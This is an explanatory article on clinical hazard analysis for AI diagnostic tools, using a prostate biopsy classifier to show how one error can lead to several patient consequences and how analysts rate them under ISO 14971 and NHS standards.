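# Hazard analysis of AI diagnostic tools when one hazard can have several patient consequences

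## Hazards, harms and how clinicians use AI results

In hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, analysts work out how a system could contribute to harm, ideally before it does. Regulators require it of medical device makers, which now include the makers of AI diagnostic tools. These tools are software that examines a biopsy slide, scan, heart tracing or patient record and reports a finding. With most of them, a clinician still makes the final decision, so a wrong output does not directly injure the patient. The same error may have no effect on one patient and deprive another of the chance of treatment, so it is hard to record a single consequence for it. The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first among its patient safety concerns for 2026 (*Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, 2026).

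### One missed slide

Paige Prostate Detection is a deep-learning tool that sorts digital images of prostate biopsy slides into "benign" and "suspicious for cancer". In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) analysed what could go wrong with the tool at one of three National Health Service (NHS) trusts that took part in a trial deployment. When the tool finds nothing suspicious on a slide, it outputs only the line "Suspicious Tissue not detected". This line could appear for a slide that does contain cancer.

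The pathologist may still see the tumour on the slide and report it, perhaps after ordering immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that helps to settle doubtful cases. The patient's diagnosis is then delayed slightly, if at all.

If the pathologist also misses the tumour on that slide, they may still find it on another. At the hospital that Jia and colleagues describe, clinicians take samples from several places in the prostate. The laboratory sets the tissue from each place in a block of wax, cuts three thin sections at different depths, and puts two on one slide and the third on a second slide. The pathologist reports on each sampled place and then combines the findings into one diagnosis. A tumour missed on the first slide can therefore turn up on the second, or in a sample from elsewhere, and the patient still gets a cancer diagnosis. However, the hospital's summary line gives the highest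 Gleason score (the standard grade of how aggressive a prostate cancer looks) from any sample, so if the missed slide held the worst tumour, the grade would be too low.

In the worst case, the cancer is on no other slide, or the pathologist overlooks it there as well. The report reads "benign", and the patient may lose the chance of timely treatment. Jia and colleagues put a false negative slide in their top severity category, death or permanent harm, because of this possibility.

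### The vocabulary of risk management

Most of the industry uses the definitions in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard usually known as ISO 14971. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation arises when people, property or the environment are exposed to at least one hazard. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Scilife, a software vendor, defines severity in its glossary as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard. The plural "consequences" matters because the missed slide has at least three possible consequences, which differ enormously in severity.

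ISO defines risk control as the process of deciding on measures and putting them in place so that risk falls to a specified level or stays there. In practice, people call the measures themselves risk controls. For the false negative slide, the controls Jia and colleagues list include validation of the model before release, training that shows pathologists examples of the tool's failures, the instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, and the extra stain. The risk that remains after these controls is the residual risk. The standard does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable, so manufacturers have to set their own criteria.

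These definitions fit a burst hose or a live wire better than they fit a line of text. Nobody can be directly injured by an incorrect display, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, points out; the display is one link in a chain. Its example is a software bug that makes a program show the wrong medicine, which the patient takes and which sends him into allergic shock. Some companies reserve the word "hazard" for the last link before the patient is exposed, here the wrong medicine. Others use it for the device's own outward failure, here the wrong display. Both usages are compatible with the standard. Carried over to the missed slide, they look like this:

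| Link in the chain | Hazard as the last link before exposure | Hazard as the device's outward failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model misclassifies the slide | Root cause | Root cause |
| The screen shows "Suspicious Tissue not detected" | Intermediate link | Hazard |
| The pathologist's report contains no cancer | Hazard | Intermediate link |
| The patient goes without treatment | Hazardous situation | Hazardous situation |
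| The cancer advances | Harm | Harm |

Whether the hazard is the wrong report or the tool's wrong output determines where the clinician appears in the analysis. If the hazard is the wrong report, a pathologist who catches the tool's error has prevented the hazard, and the analysis of consequences leaves out the harmless outcomes. If the hazard is the wrong output, the pathologist acts after the hazard has occurred, and the analyst has to follow every path that leads from it. Jia and colleagues treat the wrong output as the hazard, and so do most analyses of diagnostic software that use "false negative" or "false positive" as the hazard.

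The probability of harm, which ISO uses to define risk, can also be confused with the probability of a wrong output. Jia and colleagues deliberately estimated the second, reasoning that clinicians are very good at keeping harm away from patients and that the system's behaviour is what needs to be understood. That choice is defensible, but a rating that combines the frequency of the tool's errors with the severity of a missed cancer is not a risk in ISO's sense, and it will overstate the danger if pathologists catch most of the errors.

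### How often the tool is wrong

Two numbers usually describe a diagnostic tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it leaves unflagged. False negatives lower sensitivity, and false positives lower specificity.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting in the Articulate Pro study* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of the same prostate tool in 1,049 cases at three NHS hospitals. In one phase at the first hospital, the final reports classed 211 cases as cancer or as "atypical small acinar proliferation", a category for tissue that looks suspicious but isn't clearly malignant. The tool had flagged 204 of them, a sensitivity of 96.7%. It had left 23 of the 39 benign cases unflagged, a specificity of 59.0%.

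A pathologist who sees a negative result needs to know how far to trust it, which depends on the share of negative results that are right. The tool gave 30 negatives in that phase, and 23 of them (76.7%) were right. This low figure should not carry too much weight, because all seven wrong negatives were in the ambiguous category, and 60 of 62 negatives were right in a later phase at the same hospital. It is slightly worrying, though, that the pathologists valued this output most. In a survey by Browning and colleagues at the end, the pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the tool's most useful function, and all eight who replied agreed that the tool did not generally miss suspicious areas.

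All these figures are for whole cases, which is closer to how pathologists report than counting slides. They also depend on which diagnosis is taken as correct. Browning and colleagues compared the tool with the final diagnosis, which the pathologist had reached with the tool's help. At the second hospital, the tool missed two definite cancers in the same phase, which we know because the pathologist identified them in the final reports. Had the pathologist missed them as well, the study would have counted both cases as correct negatives. Such a comparison therefore cannot detect cancers that both the tool and the pathologist miss, which is the outcome that matters most to a safety analyst.

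### When the clinician sees the result

In a second read, the clinician examines the case and reaches an opinion before looking at the AI output. In a concurrent read, the output is available alongside the images from the start. At the NHS hospitals, the pathologist could click an "AI button" at any point during the review. According to Jia and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the prostate tool for second reading only, whereas its UK and European marks cover both uses.

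The order matters because when and how clinicians see the tool's result affects how many of its missed cancers they miss too. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the tool misses, and let *c* be the share of those that the clinician also misses. The share of all cancers missed by both is then *m* × *c*. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tool misses 3% of cancers. If the clinician also misses 10% of those, both miss 3 cancers in 1,000. If the clinician misses 30% of them, both miss 9 in 1,000, even though the tool's miss rate is the same.

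In a strict second read, the clinician has already searched the whole slide before seeing the AI result, so a negative result can cause harm only if it leads them to dismiss something they found. *c* should therefore be close to the clinician's unaided miss rate on the same cases. That rate may be higher than their average miss rate, because a slide that is hard for the software may also be hard for a person. In a concurrent read, the clinician may see the negative result before finishing the search, and may search less carefully because of it.

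Even when the AI is used only as a second reader, it can influence the clinician's first reading. Browning and colleagues describe a pathologist who noticed a tiny suspicious spot, leaned towards calling it benign, and considered ordering the extra stain. He knew that the AI result was still to come and expected it to flag the spot, so he recorded the case as benign. The tool did flag it, and the stain showed a low-grade cancer. Without the tool, he would have ordered the stain anyway. Expecting a second read had therefore changed his first one, and if the tool had missed the spot, the stain might never have been done. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that the clinician's first opinion may not be fully independent of the AI.

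Second reading also takes extra time. The third hospital read only 11 cases that way before giving up, although much of the burden came from the study's own data entry and compulsory reviews. With concurrent reading, the first hospital finished its cases about 30 hours sooner on average than it had without AI (the other two showed no significant change). Hospitals that buy such tools to save time therefore have a reason to prefer concurrent reading, which gives the clinician less protection from the tool's misses. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), a guide for clinicians who use AI on medical images, warns of risks whether the AI views the images first or second.

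A prescreen goes further, because the clinician looks only at what the tool has flagged. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* (2021) tested the prostate tool this way on slides from Yale Medicine. A pathologist would have had to review only 589 of 1,876 biopsy cores (31.4%). But *c* is 1 for the cores that nobody reviews, and any cancer the tool misses in them goes unseen unless another core from the same patient reveals it.

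Alerting software runs in the background and contacts the clinician only when it detects something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which four stroke centres used software that looked for blocked large arteries on brain scans and messaged the treating team. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes earlier with the software. A false alarm puts the scan in front of someone who can check it. If the software misses a blockage, it sends no message, and the clinician may not be thinking about that patient. Catching the error then depends on a doctor reaching the scan in the usual way, and on whether this still happens as quickly as it did before the alerts were introduced.

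### Following, overlooking and ignoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system failed to flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, as Sánchez notes, and later in clinical software. It takes two forms. In an error of commission the clinician follows wrong advice: the tool marks a benign spot as cancer, and he calls it cancer. In an error of omission he fails to notice something because the system did not point it out, as with the missed slide. (Jia and colleagues use the same pair of words for the software, so that a false negative by the tool is itself an "omission". Researchers who study automation bias mean the person's error.)

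Most evidence on automation bias in diagnosis comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without AI, or with correct and incorrect AI results. These studies measure *c* most directly, because the researchers know which cases contain cancer and which AI results are wrong. Sánchez reviews one study for each form of the bias, both in mammography. In one, radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when the suggested category was wrong. In the other, ten NHS readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. They found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when they had the prompts.

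For hazard analysis, reader studies are better evidence that AI errors can mislead clinicians than of how often this happens. Researchers usually include far more AI errors than a clinic would encounter, because otherwise there would be too few to analyse, and no patient is harmed if a reader is careless. Browning and colleagues add that the design suits straightforward comparisons of yes-or-no decisions but carries over poorly to live practice, where reading every case twice may delay patients' results.

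It is also unclear whether physicians are misled because the advice comes from a machine. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If that result holds up, some of what is called automation bias is just how doctors treat advice when they are unsure.

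The opposite failure, in which a clinician ignores correct advice, gets less attention. The patient then gets no benefit from the tool's correct result. In a trial of GPT-4, a language model, doctors who had access to it reasoned no better than those without, although the model scored higher on its own. The researchers suggested that the doctors might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this, and Sánchez rightly treats it as a hypothesis. Wrongly dismissed advice is also easy to overlook in hospital data. When the final report is taken as the truth, as it was in the prostate study, a real cancer that the tool flags and the pathologist dismisses is recorded as the tool's false positive.

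## How analysts decide which consequences are credible

A safety team records its hazards in a hazard log, a table that usually has one box for severity and one for likelihood for each hazard. The missed slide has several possible consequences, so the team has to choose which one to enter or make room for several.

### Three rating rules

A team using the worst-credible rule rates the most severe consequence it considers realistic. Jia and colleagues used this rule to choose the severity for the missed slide. A team using the most-likely rule rates the consequence it expects in most cases. A team can also list every credible consequence and give each one its own severity and likelihood.

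A hazard's rating can change a good deal depending on which rule the analysts use. The safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a specification for shared care records, uses a typical risk matrix, with five levels of likelihood, five of severity and ratings from 1 to 5. The hazards in the table below and their likelihood and severity levels are invented, but the ratings come from that matrix.

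| Hazard | Consequence | Severity | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags benign tissue | Extra stain and an anxious wait | Significant | Very high | 4 |
| Tool flags benign tissue | Needless surgery with lasting injury | Major | Very low | 2 |
| Tool leaves cancer unflagged | Pathologist finds it anyway | Minor | High | 2 |
| Tool leaves cancer unflagged | Cancer goes untreated | Catastrophic | Low | 4 |

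For the unflagged cancer, the most-likely rule gives a 2, which doesn't account for the patient who goes untreated. The worst-credible rule gives a 2 for the flagged benign tissue because the worst outcome is so rare, and that rating leaves out the everyday burden on patients. Rating the worst case is therefore not always the cautious choice on this matrix.

In the safety case, the NHS team used the highest combined value of severity and likelihood. They seem to have rated the possible outcomes separately and kept the highest result, which would be 4 for both hazards in the table. However, very different risks can get the same rating. On the same matrix, a catastrophic consequence of very low likelihood and a minor one of very high likelihood both get a 3.

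A team can apply the worst-credible rule with hardly any data on what happens to patients. But almost any error by a cancer tool can lead to death by some route, so every hazard gets the same severity and the rating no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first. Teams using the rule are also tempted to pair the severity of a death with the frequency of the tool's errors, which overstates the risk.

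The most-likely rule matches what staff see, and a hospital can collect data on ordinary outcomes within weeks. But if clinicians are good at their jobs, the most likely consequence of nearly every AI error is that somebody notices it, so hardly any of a diagnostic tool's hazards would be rated as serious under this rule.

Rating each consequence separately loses the least information. It is the only rule that distinguishes a tool whose errors cause many short delays from one whose errors cause a few deaths. However, it requires a probability for every path, which teams rarely have. It can also make a risk look smaller than it is, because a 4% chance of serious harm can be split into four rows of 1%, each acceptable on its own. The team should add up rows of similar severity before comparing them with its criteria.

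### What the standards settle

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and the severity of that harm, so both estimates must refer to the same harm whichever rule the team follows. An annex to the standard states that one hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and each of those to several harms. ISO/TR 24971, the general guidance on applying the standard, supplies questions and analysis techniques, but as a technical report it cannot impose requirements. The manufacturer still has to choose a rule and justify it.

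In June 2026, ISO published the first edition of ISO/TS 24971-2, a newer companion to ISO 14971 that deals with machine learning and leaves that standard's requirements unchanged (ISO, 2026). NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reviewed it a month later in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF considered the most useful part to be a table of 15 rows that connects hazards, including users' excessive trust in the device, with sequences of events, harms and possible controls. It also found that manufacturers can learn from the document what to worry about, but rarely how much or how to measure it. A team that wants numbers for its hazard log will therefore need another source.

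The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because such models fit the specification's definition of machine learning. For example, a manufacturer that uses a language model only to sort cases into fixed categories has to decide for itself whether the specification applies to its device.

In England, two NHS standards also apply to health software: DCB0129 for its manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy and use it. White (2019), in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, traces both to 2009 and notes that the NHS extended them to medical devices in 2018. In guidance available in July 2026, the NHS still told developers who put a medical device into a health IT system to comply with DCB0129 as well as ISO 14971.

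Both standards define clinical risk much as ISO defines risk. In the process that White describes, the team estimates the severity and likelihood of "the harm outcome", in the singular, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the team adds controls and estimates again. If the risk is still too high and no further control is practical, the team weighs it against the clinical benefit. Hospitals' general risk matrices can help teams pair severity with likelihood. *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, uses the likelihood of the consequence, which steers staff away from scoring how often the hazard occurs.

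Older safety fields have not settled how to decide which consequences are credible either. The 1993 edition of MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, defined severity by the worst credible mishap, while the 2000 edition used the most reasonable credible mishap. The later wording gives analysts more room to exclude far-fetched mishaps, but someone still has to judge which ones are reasonable.

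### Following the error to the patient

ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into two factors:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to the harm in question. The division is clear for an infusion pump, where P1 covers the pump running too fast while attached to a patient, and P2 covers the resulting overdose causing that harm.

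For diagnostic software, the team has to decide where P1 ends. If the hazardous situation is a patient going without treatment, everything the pathologist does belongs to P1. If the team treats a wrong mark in front of a pathologist as the exposure, the pathologist belongs to P2. The product is the same either way, as long as the team counts every link once. Putting the pathologist under P2 is more convenient here, because the team can then draw an event tree, a diagram that starts from the wrong mark and branches wherever events can take a different course. Each branch ends in a consequence with its own P2:

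P(consequence *i*) = P1 × P2(*i*)

If the tree includes the harmless endings, the P2 values add up to 1, which gives the team a simple check on its arithmetic.

In an invented example, a laboratory reads 10,000 slides, each showing cancer and each from a different patient. The AI tool marks the wrong spot on 100 slides (1%). Of these wrong marks, 5 (5%) mislead the pathologist into overlooking the tumour. For 1 of those 5 patients (20%), no other slide shows the cancer, so the patient leaves without a diagnosis. The table gives the whole tree and repeats it for a laboratory where 20% of the wrong marks mislead the pathologist.

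| What follows a wrong mark | P2 if 5% mislead | Patients | P2 if 20% mislead | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist finds the tumour anyway | 0.95 | 95 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Pathologist overlooks it, but another slide shows cancer | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Pathologist overlooks it, and no other slide shows cancer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 4 |

P1 is 0.01 in both laboratories, so the probability of a missed patient is 1 in 10,000 in the first and 4 in 10,000 in the second. The tool is equally accurate in both, and the difference comes entirely from how the pathologists respond to it. The team could also divide the last row further, since some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never harm the patient. It would need data on untreated cancer rather than on AI to do this.

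If the chance of a missed patient is one in 10,000 per slide, a laboratory that reads 50,000 such slides over the life of the tool should expect five missed patients. Few people would call that negligible, but the chance for a single slide seems to fit "very low" on the NHS matrix, which describes that level as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. RDaSH recommends a frequency-based score in most circumstances, which at least makes the team consider how often the consequence will occur rather than a single slide.

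### When the same tumour defeats both

The multiplication is valid only if each percentage describes the cases that have reached that branch. The 5% in the example, like *c* earlier, is a share of the slides on which the tool had already gone wrong, so the pathologist's average miss rate is a poor substitute for it.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 slides contain very small tumours, and neither the tool nor the pathologist errs on the other 9,000. The tool marks the wrong spot on 100 of the small tumours, and the pathologist overlooks 500 of them. Across all 10,000 slides, the error rates are still 1% and 5%, so a team that multiplies the averages again expects both to fail on 5 slides. But all the errors occur among the same 1,000 slides, where the rates are 10% and 50%. Even if the tool's mark has no influence on the pathologist, both fail on 5% of those slides, or 50 slides.

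The 20% chance that no other slide shows the cancer is also too low for these patients, because a small tumour is less likely to extend into another sample. If the chance is 60%, 30 patients go undiagnosed instead of 1. These numbers are deliberately extreme, but multiplying the averages understates how many tumours both the tool and the pathologist miss whenever the same feature makes a case hard for both. The team can avoid this error by measuring how often pathologists miss the tumour on slides that the tool got wrong, or by drawing separate trees for small and large tumours.

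### Evidence that a consequence is credible

Analysts have to rule out some consequences as not credible, because any hazard could lead to death through some chain of accidents. White gives no numerical threshold and leaves the decision to the people in the workshop, as most teams probably do. They may use the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a mixed group asks what would happen if a step went wrong. They may also use failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the failure of each part to its effect on the whole system. The final draft of ISO's machine learning guidance, which went to a vote in February 2026, recommends including people who know the clinical workflow, as well as specialists in data, software and usability.

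Expert judgment is the only kind of evidence that can cover a path to harm nobody has yet seen. Experts' estimates of how often patients will be harmed in that way deserve less trust. White notes that a SWIFT session also depends heavily on the competence of the person running it.

Incident reports are strong evidence that a consequence can occur. White cites a review of 850 health IT events that staff reported to the NHS between 2005 and 2011, three of which had resulted in death, so death from faulty health software is a credible consequence. Analysts cannot estimate P2 from these reports, however, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. Staff have little reason to report an AI error that they caught in time, and a missed cancer may come to light years later without anyone connecting it to the tool.

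Reader studies, by contrast, yield a rate, although one from an artificial setting. They end with the reading, so they cannot show whether another slide would have saved the patient. To find that out, the hospital has to follow real patients after the tool is in use. ISO recommends that manufacturers consider monitoring performance, for instance through periodic tests with new data. Such tests show whether P1 is drifting, but estimating P2 requires patient follow-up.

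### What a few events can show

Suppose that a hospital follows *n* wrong marks and none of them leads to a missed cancer. If the true probability of a miss is *p*, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with the data. For large *n*,

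*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, the value at which the chance of seeing no more than one miss is 5%. Both bounds are one-sided. The upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals are higher, at about 3.7/*n* with no misses and 5.6/*n* with one.

A reader study with 60 wrong marks, none of which misled a pathologist, would therefore be compatible with a rate of 5%, the figure in the invented example. To show that fewer than 1% of wrong marks lead to a missed patient, the hospital would have to follow about 300 of them without a miss. At one wrong mark per 100 slides with cancer, that would take about 30,000 such slides, or about 47,000 if one miss occurred.

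Analysts can easily use the wrong number for *n*. A vendor that has seen no harm in 10,000 cancer slides can claim a bound of 3 in 10,000 per slide, but if the tool made only 100 wrong marks on those slides, the bound on harm after a wrong mark is 3%. The calculation also assumes that follow-up finds every missed cancer. If it finds only half, the bound doubles. We also learn less about pathologists in general from 60 readings by one pathologist than from one reading each by 60 of them.

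Sometimes there is too little data even for a rough bound. In the draft, ISO advises teams that cannot estimate the probability of harm to estimate the risk from severity alone, and says this may apply to some machine learning risks. The advice amounts to the worst-credible rule without the likelihood. It is prudent, but it would give the same rating to the laboratory with one missed patient and the laboratory with four, and to a tool whose errors clinicians almost always catch and one whose errors they usually follow. ISO suggests usability evaluations as one way to improve the estimate.

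### Writing the harm into the hazard

A team can't rate a consequence that it hasn't written down. White, a safety engineer at NHS Digital, which then ran the NHS's national IT systems, examined 54 hazard descriptions from logs that manufacturers and care organisations had submitted over eight years. By his reading, 20 described a cause, 27 an effect on the care process and 2 both. None named the harm to the patient, and only two did when he included the logs' separate fields for the hazard's name and its clinical impact. He also spot-checked the accompanying safety cases and did not find the harm there.

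He also sent a survey to the more than 200 groups that commissioned local health services in England. Only seven people answered any of it, and four answered every question. All seven picked the right definition of a hazard from a list of three. They then had to classify four elements of a short story: wrong codes in the software, a second person's check of the codes, a wrong result from a risk calculator, and a patient taking statins without needing them. Nobody got all four right, although two left the question blank.

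Seven replies are weak evidence, as White accepts, and his answer key is debatable. In it, he classed the calculator's wrong result as the hazard and the needless statins as the accident. Under the framework he then proposed, the wrong result would be an effect, and giving the patient the statins would be the hazard. Some of the confusion he found may therefore come from the same disagreement that device makers have over which event is the hazard.

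The framework describes each hazard in a short account with four parts: a cause, its effect on the planned care, the hazard at the point where care reaches the patient, and the harm. In one of White's examples, the patient's allergy is missing from a shared record (cause), so the prescriber doesn't see it (effect). The patient receives the drug (hazard) and goes into toxic shock (harm). The chain of events for the missed slide has the same four parts.

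White developed the framework for ordinary health software and expected it to need changes for medical devices, because devices usually act directly on the patient. That reason hardly applies to a diagnostic tool, which acts through a clinician, like a records system.

He tried the framework with a company that was adding the National Early Warning Score to its hospital records software. The score combines six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, to identify patients becoming seriously ill. Six people, including three clinical consultants, started at the points where a decision affects the patient and worked backwards through a diagram of the care process. They produced two hazard descriptions in about 20 minutes. In one, the score is too low, no alert appears, the nurse doesn't assess the patient, and the emergency response team doesn't come while the patient deteriorates. In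 the other, the score is too high, the nurse misjudges the patient, and the team comes unnecessarily, which distresses the patient.

The false alarm shows where the framework falls short for hazards with several consequences. When explaining the example, White mentioned both the patient's distress and the strain on the response team's service to the rest of the hospital, but the finished description includes only the distress. The strain could well be more dangerous if another patient has to wait for the team. Each description follows one path to one harm, so analysts who stop there in effect choose a single consequence without comparing it with the others. White also shows how to turn the description into the start of a bow tie diagram, which has the causes of a hazard on the left, its consequences on the right and the controls in between. The right-hand side has room for the consequences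 that the description leaves out.

The company planned to adopt the method, although its staff said the outcomes had become generic and they weren't confident it captured every hazard. The other evaluations were mainly surveys of opinion. White approached 11 experienced clinical safety officers, the clinicians who oversee this work, and all eight who completed his form said the framework helped. At a conference workshop, 28 of 60 delegates gave feedback, and 19 thought it produced meaningful descriptions and 21 thought it was practical. All 13 people who returned forms after a training course approved of it. But White knew the safety officers from his work and presented the framework himself at the workshop and the course. Nobody compared the ratings of teams that used it with those of teams that didn't, so we know practitioners like it but not whether it helps them pick the right consequences.

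### Whether the clinician counts as a risk control

In the first version of the event tree, the pathologist prevents 95 of the 100 wrong marks from causing any harm. This seems to be a risk control, and ISO's draft lists human oversight "with intervention mechanisms" as an example of a protective measure. Protective measures rank below inherently safe design and above information for safety, which includes warnings and training. A line in the manual telling the pathologist to make the final decision is only information for safety, the weakest kind of control. To count as a protective measure, the oversight needs some means of intervening, and ISO suggests usability evaluation as a way to verify that the oversight works.

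People can catch only the errors they can see. White describes a consultant who prescribes the right drug, which the software changes to another. The pharmacist prepares the wrong drug, one nurse checks it against the altered prescription, and a second nurse gives it to the patient. All three follow their procedures correctly, but they see only what the software shows them. A pathologist is much better able to catch an error, because they can examine the tissue itself.

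In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) are concerned that the person nearest to the patient can become a "liability sink", who takes the blame for AI outputs that they didn't create and may not fully understand. The researchers map who is responsible for which task during development and use, then search the map for failures in the style of a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team tests each step against guidewords such as "early", "late" and "never". The guidewords they build on also include "unassigned" and "not communicated". In one of their two examples, an AI tool helps a clinician by predicting further illnesses in people with type 2 diabetes. They use this example to examine how problems in the engineers' work become risks that the clinician has to manage.

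The same guidewords apply easily to the pathologist's check. "Not communicated" fits a developer who knows the tool often misses very small tumours but doesn't tell the laboratory. "Late" fits an AI result that arrives after the pathologist has signed the report. "Unassigned" fits slides the tool could not process, if the laboratory hasn't decided who should examine them. In each case, the hazard log may list the pathologist as a control even though somebody else has made the check ineffective.

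It would also be a mistake to leave the clinician out and assume that every wrong mark misleads the pathologist. The example would then have 20 missed patients instead of 1, and the team could no longer distinguish careful use of the tool from careless use. It is better to include clinicians at the error rate that the evidence supports. If pathologists had seen 60 wrong marks without being misled, a cautious team would still assume that up to 5% of wrong marks might mislead them.

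The team also has to avoid counting the clinician's review twice. In the NHS process, the first risk estimate includes the effect of existing controls, so it should already reflect that the pathologist catches 95% of wrong marks. If the team then adds "pathologist reviews every slide" as a new control and reduces the estimate by another 95%, the expected number of missed patients falls from 1 to 0.05, although nothing in the laboratory has changed.

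## The wrong spot on a prostate biopsy slide

Jia and colleagues published a detailed hazard analysis of the prostate tool, giving causes, controls, a probability, a severity and a rating for each of eight hazards. One hazard is a marker on the wrong part of a slide that contains cancer. They knew of two consequences. In an earlier study, a pathologist had changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign, while pathologists at the NHS hospital had found the cancer anyway. Jia and colleagues rated the severity as negligible, based on what happened at the hospital.

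### What appears on the screen

The hospital used two modules of Paige Prostate Suite. When the detection module labels a slide suspicious, it puts a single marker, the "focus of interest", at the spot most likely to contain cancer. It also provides a tissue map, an overlay that fogs out everything the model does not classify as suspicious. The slide then goes to the grading module, which outputs a Gleason score and the length and percentage of tumour.

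A Gleason score adds the grades of two growth patterns, the most common one on the slide and the highest-grade one among the rest. A slide with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. In practice scores run from 6 to 10, and a newer scheme sorts them into Grade Groups 1 to 5.

The company trained the detection module on slides labelled only with the pathology report's diagnosis, cancerous or benign, without tumour outlines. The model learned to locate cancer only as a by-product of learning whether a slide contains any, so it can label a slide correctly and still mark the wrong spot.

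Each of these outputs is for a single slide. How much a patient's other slides can make up for a wrong output depends on the laboratory. Some laboratories put all three sections of a sample on one slide instead of splitting them between two, so a wrong output applies to the whole sample.

### Five guidewords, eight hazards

To find the hazards, the team used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for computer systems. Analysts follow each piece of information through the system and apply five guidewords to it: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. The team first applied the guidewords to the clinical workflow, from the biopsy to the final report, and concentrated on what the tool passes to the pathologist.

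The guideword "omission" gave a false negative slide (H1), and "commission", meaning that the system does something nobody intended, gave a false positive slide (H2). "Late" gave a delayed output (H8), and "early" has no practical meaning here. "Incorrect" gave the other five hazards, because the slide's label can be right while something else is wrong. The marker may be on benign tissue (H3). The tissue map may cover only part of the tumour (H4), the tumour and some benign tissue (H5), or only benign tissue (H6). The Gleason score may differ from the pathologist's (H7). The team deliberately called the score "discrepant" instead of "wrong", since competent pathologists often disagree about grades and more than one may be reasonable. They left out errors in tumour length because the software calculates the length from the map.

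A marker on a real but less aggressive tumour does not count as H3. The team reasoned that the marker is meant to show the most certain cancer on the slide, which need not be the most aggressive. That describes the design fairly, but a pathologist who stops at the marked tumour could still overlook a more dangerous one. Analysts use guidewords to look for departures from the intended design, so they can miss an output that works as intended but still misleads someone.

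SHARD also suits faults in data better than changes in how people work, and some analysts pair it with another method. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines it with System-Theoretic Process Analysis to study a robot that helps patients during mammograms. All eight hazards in the prostate analysis are things the tool does, and none covers a pathologist who sees the marker and stops searching. Jia and colleagues call misplaced reliance on AI "a crucial potential hazard" in their discussion, but they don't list it in the hazard table, so it has no rating.

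With help from a hospital IT manager, the team then applied the same guidewords to the technical workflow, the messages that pass between the hospital's systems and the tool. They found that the tool might fail to process a slide, return its result late, or have its result matched to the wrong patient, any of which could cause the hazards. The risk of a mismatch arose partly because the hospital did not want the tool to have direct access to patients' identities. The hospital's software therefore removes them from each slide and matches the result to the patient afterwards. A mismatch could give a patient with cancer somebody else's negative result. To prevent this, the hospital's IT specialists built a "contextual launch", which creates a unique link for each patient. The team judged that this control offset the new risk, so they left their estimate of the risk of a false negative or false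 positive slide unchanged from development.

### The ratings

The team made its own scales. A low probability means "unlikely to happen, rare, remote", a medium one means "can happen but not frequently", and a high one means that the hazard happens often. A negligible severity is no injury or a slight one. Minor and moderate cover slight and severe injuries from which the patient should recover, and significant means death or permanent harm. The two scales combine as follows:

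| Probability | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Low | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

The team does not need to mitigate a minor risk. It must either mitigate a moderate risk or justify why the benefits outweigh it, and it must mitigate every major risk. These descriptions do not quite fit the matrix. A moderate rating is supposed to mean that only "non-serious injury" is possible, but the matrix gives that rating to a rare event that kills the patient.

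| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: cancer slide labelled benign | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2: benign slide labelled suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H3: marker on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4: map covers part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5: map covers tumour and benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| H6: map covers only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
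| H7: Gleason score differs from pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8: output delayed | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The severity ratings broadly follow how much each error matters for treatment. False negatives and false positives rank highest because the decision to treat or discharge a patient depends on whether he has cancer. A false positive could also lead to unnecessary repeat biopsies. Errors in the Gleason score come next, followed by errors in the amount of tumour. The team judged all eight risks acceptable without further controls. It based the ratings on its own experience of using the tool, and two of the paper's seven authors were Paige employees.

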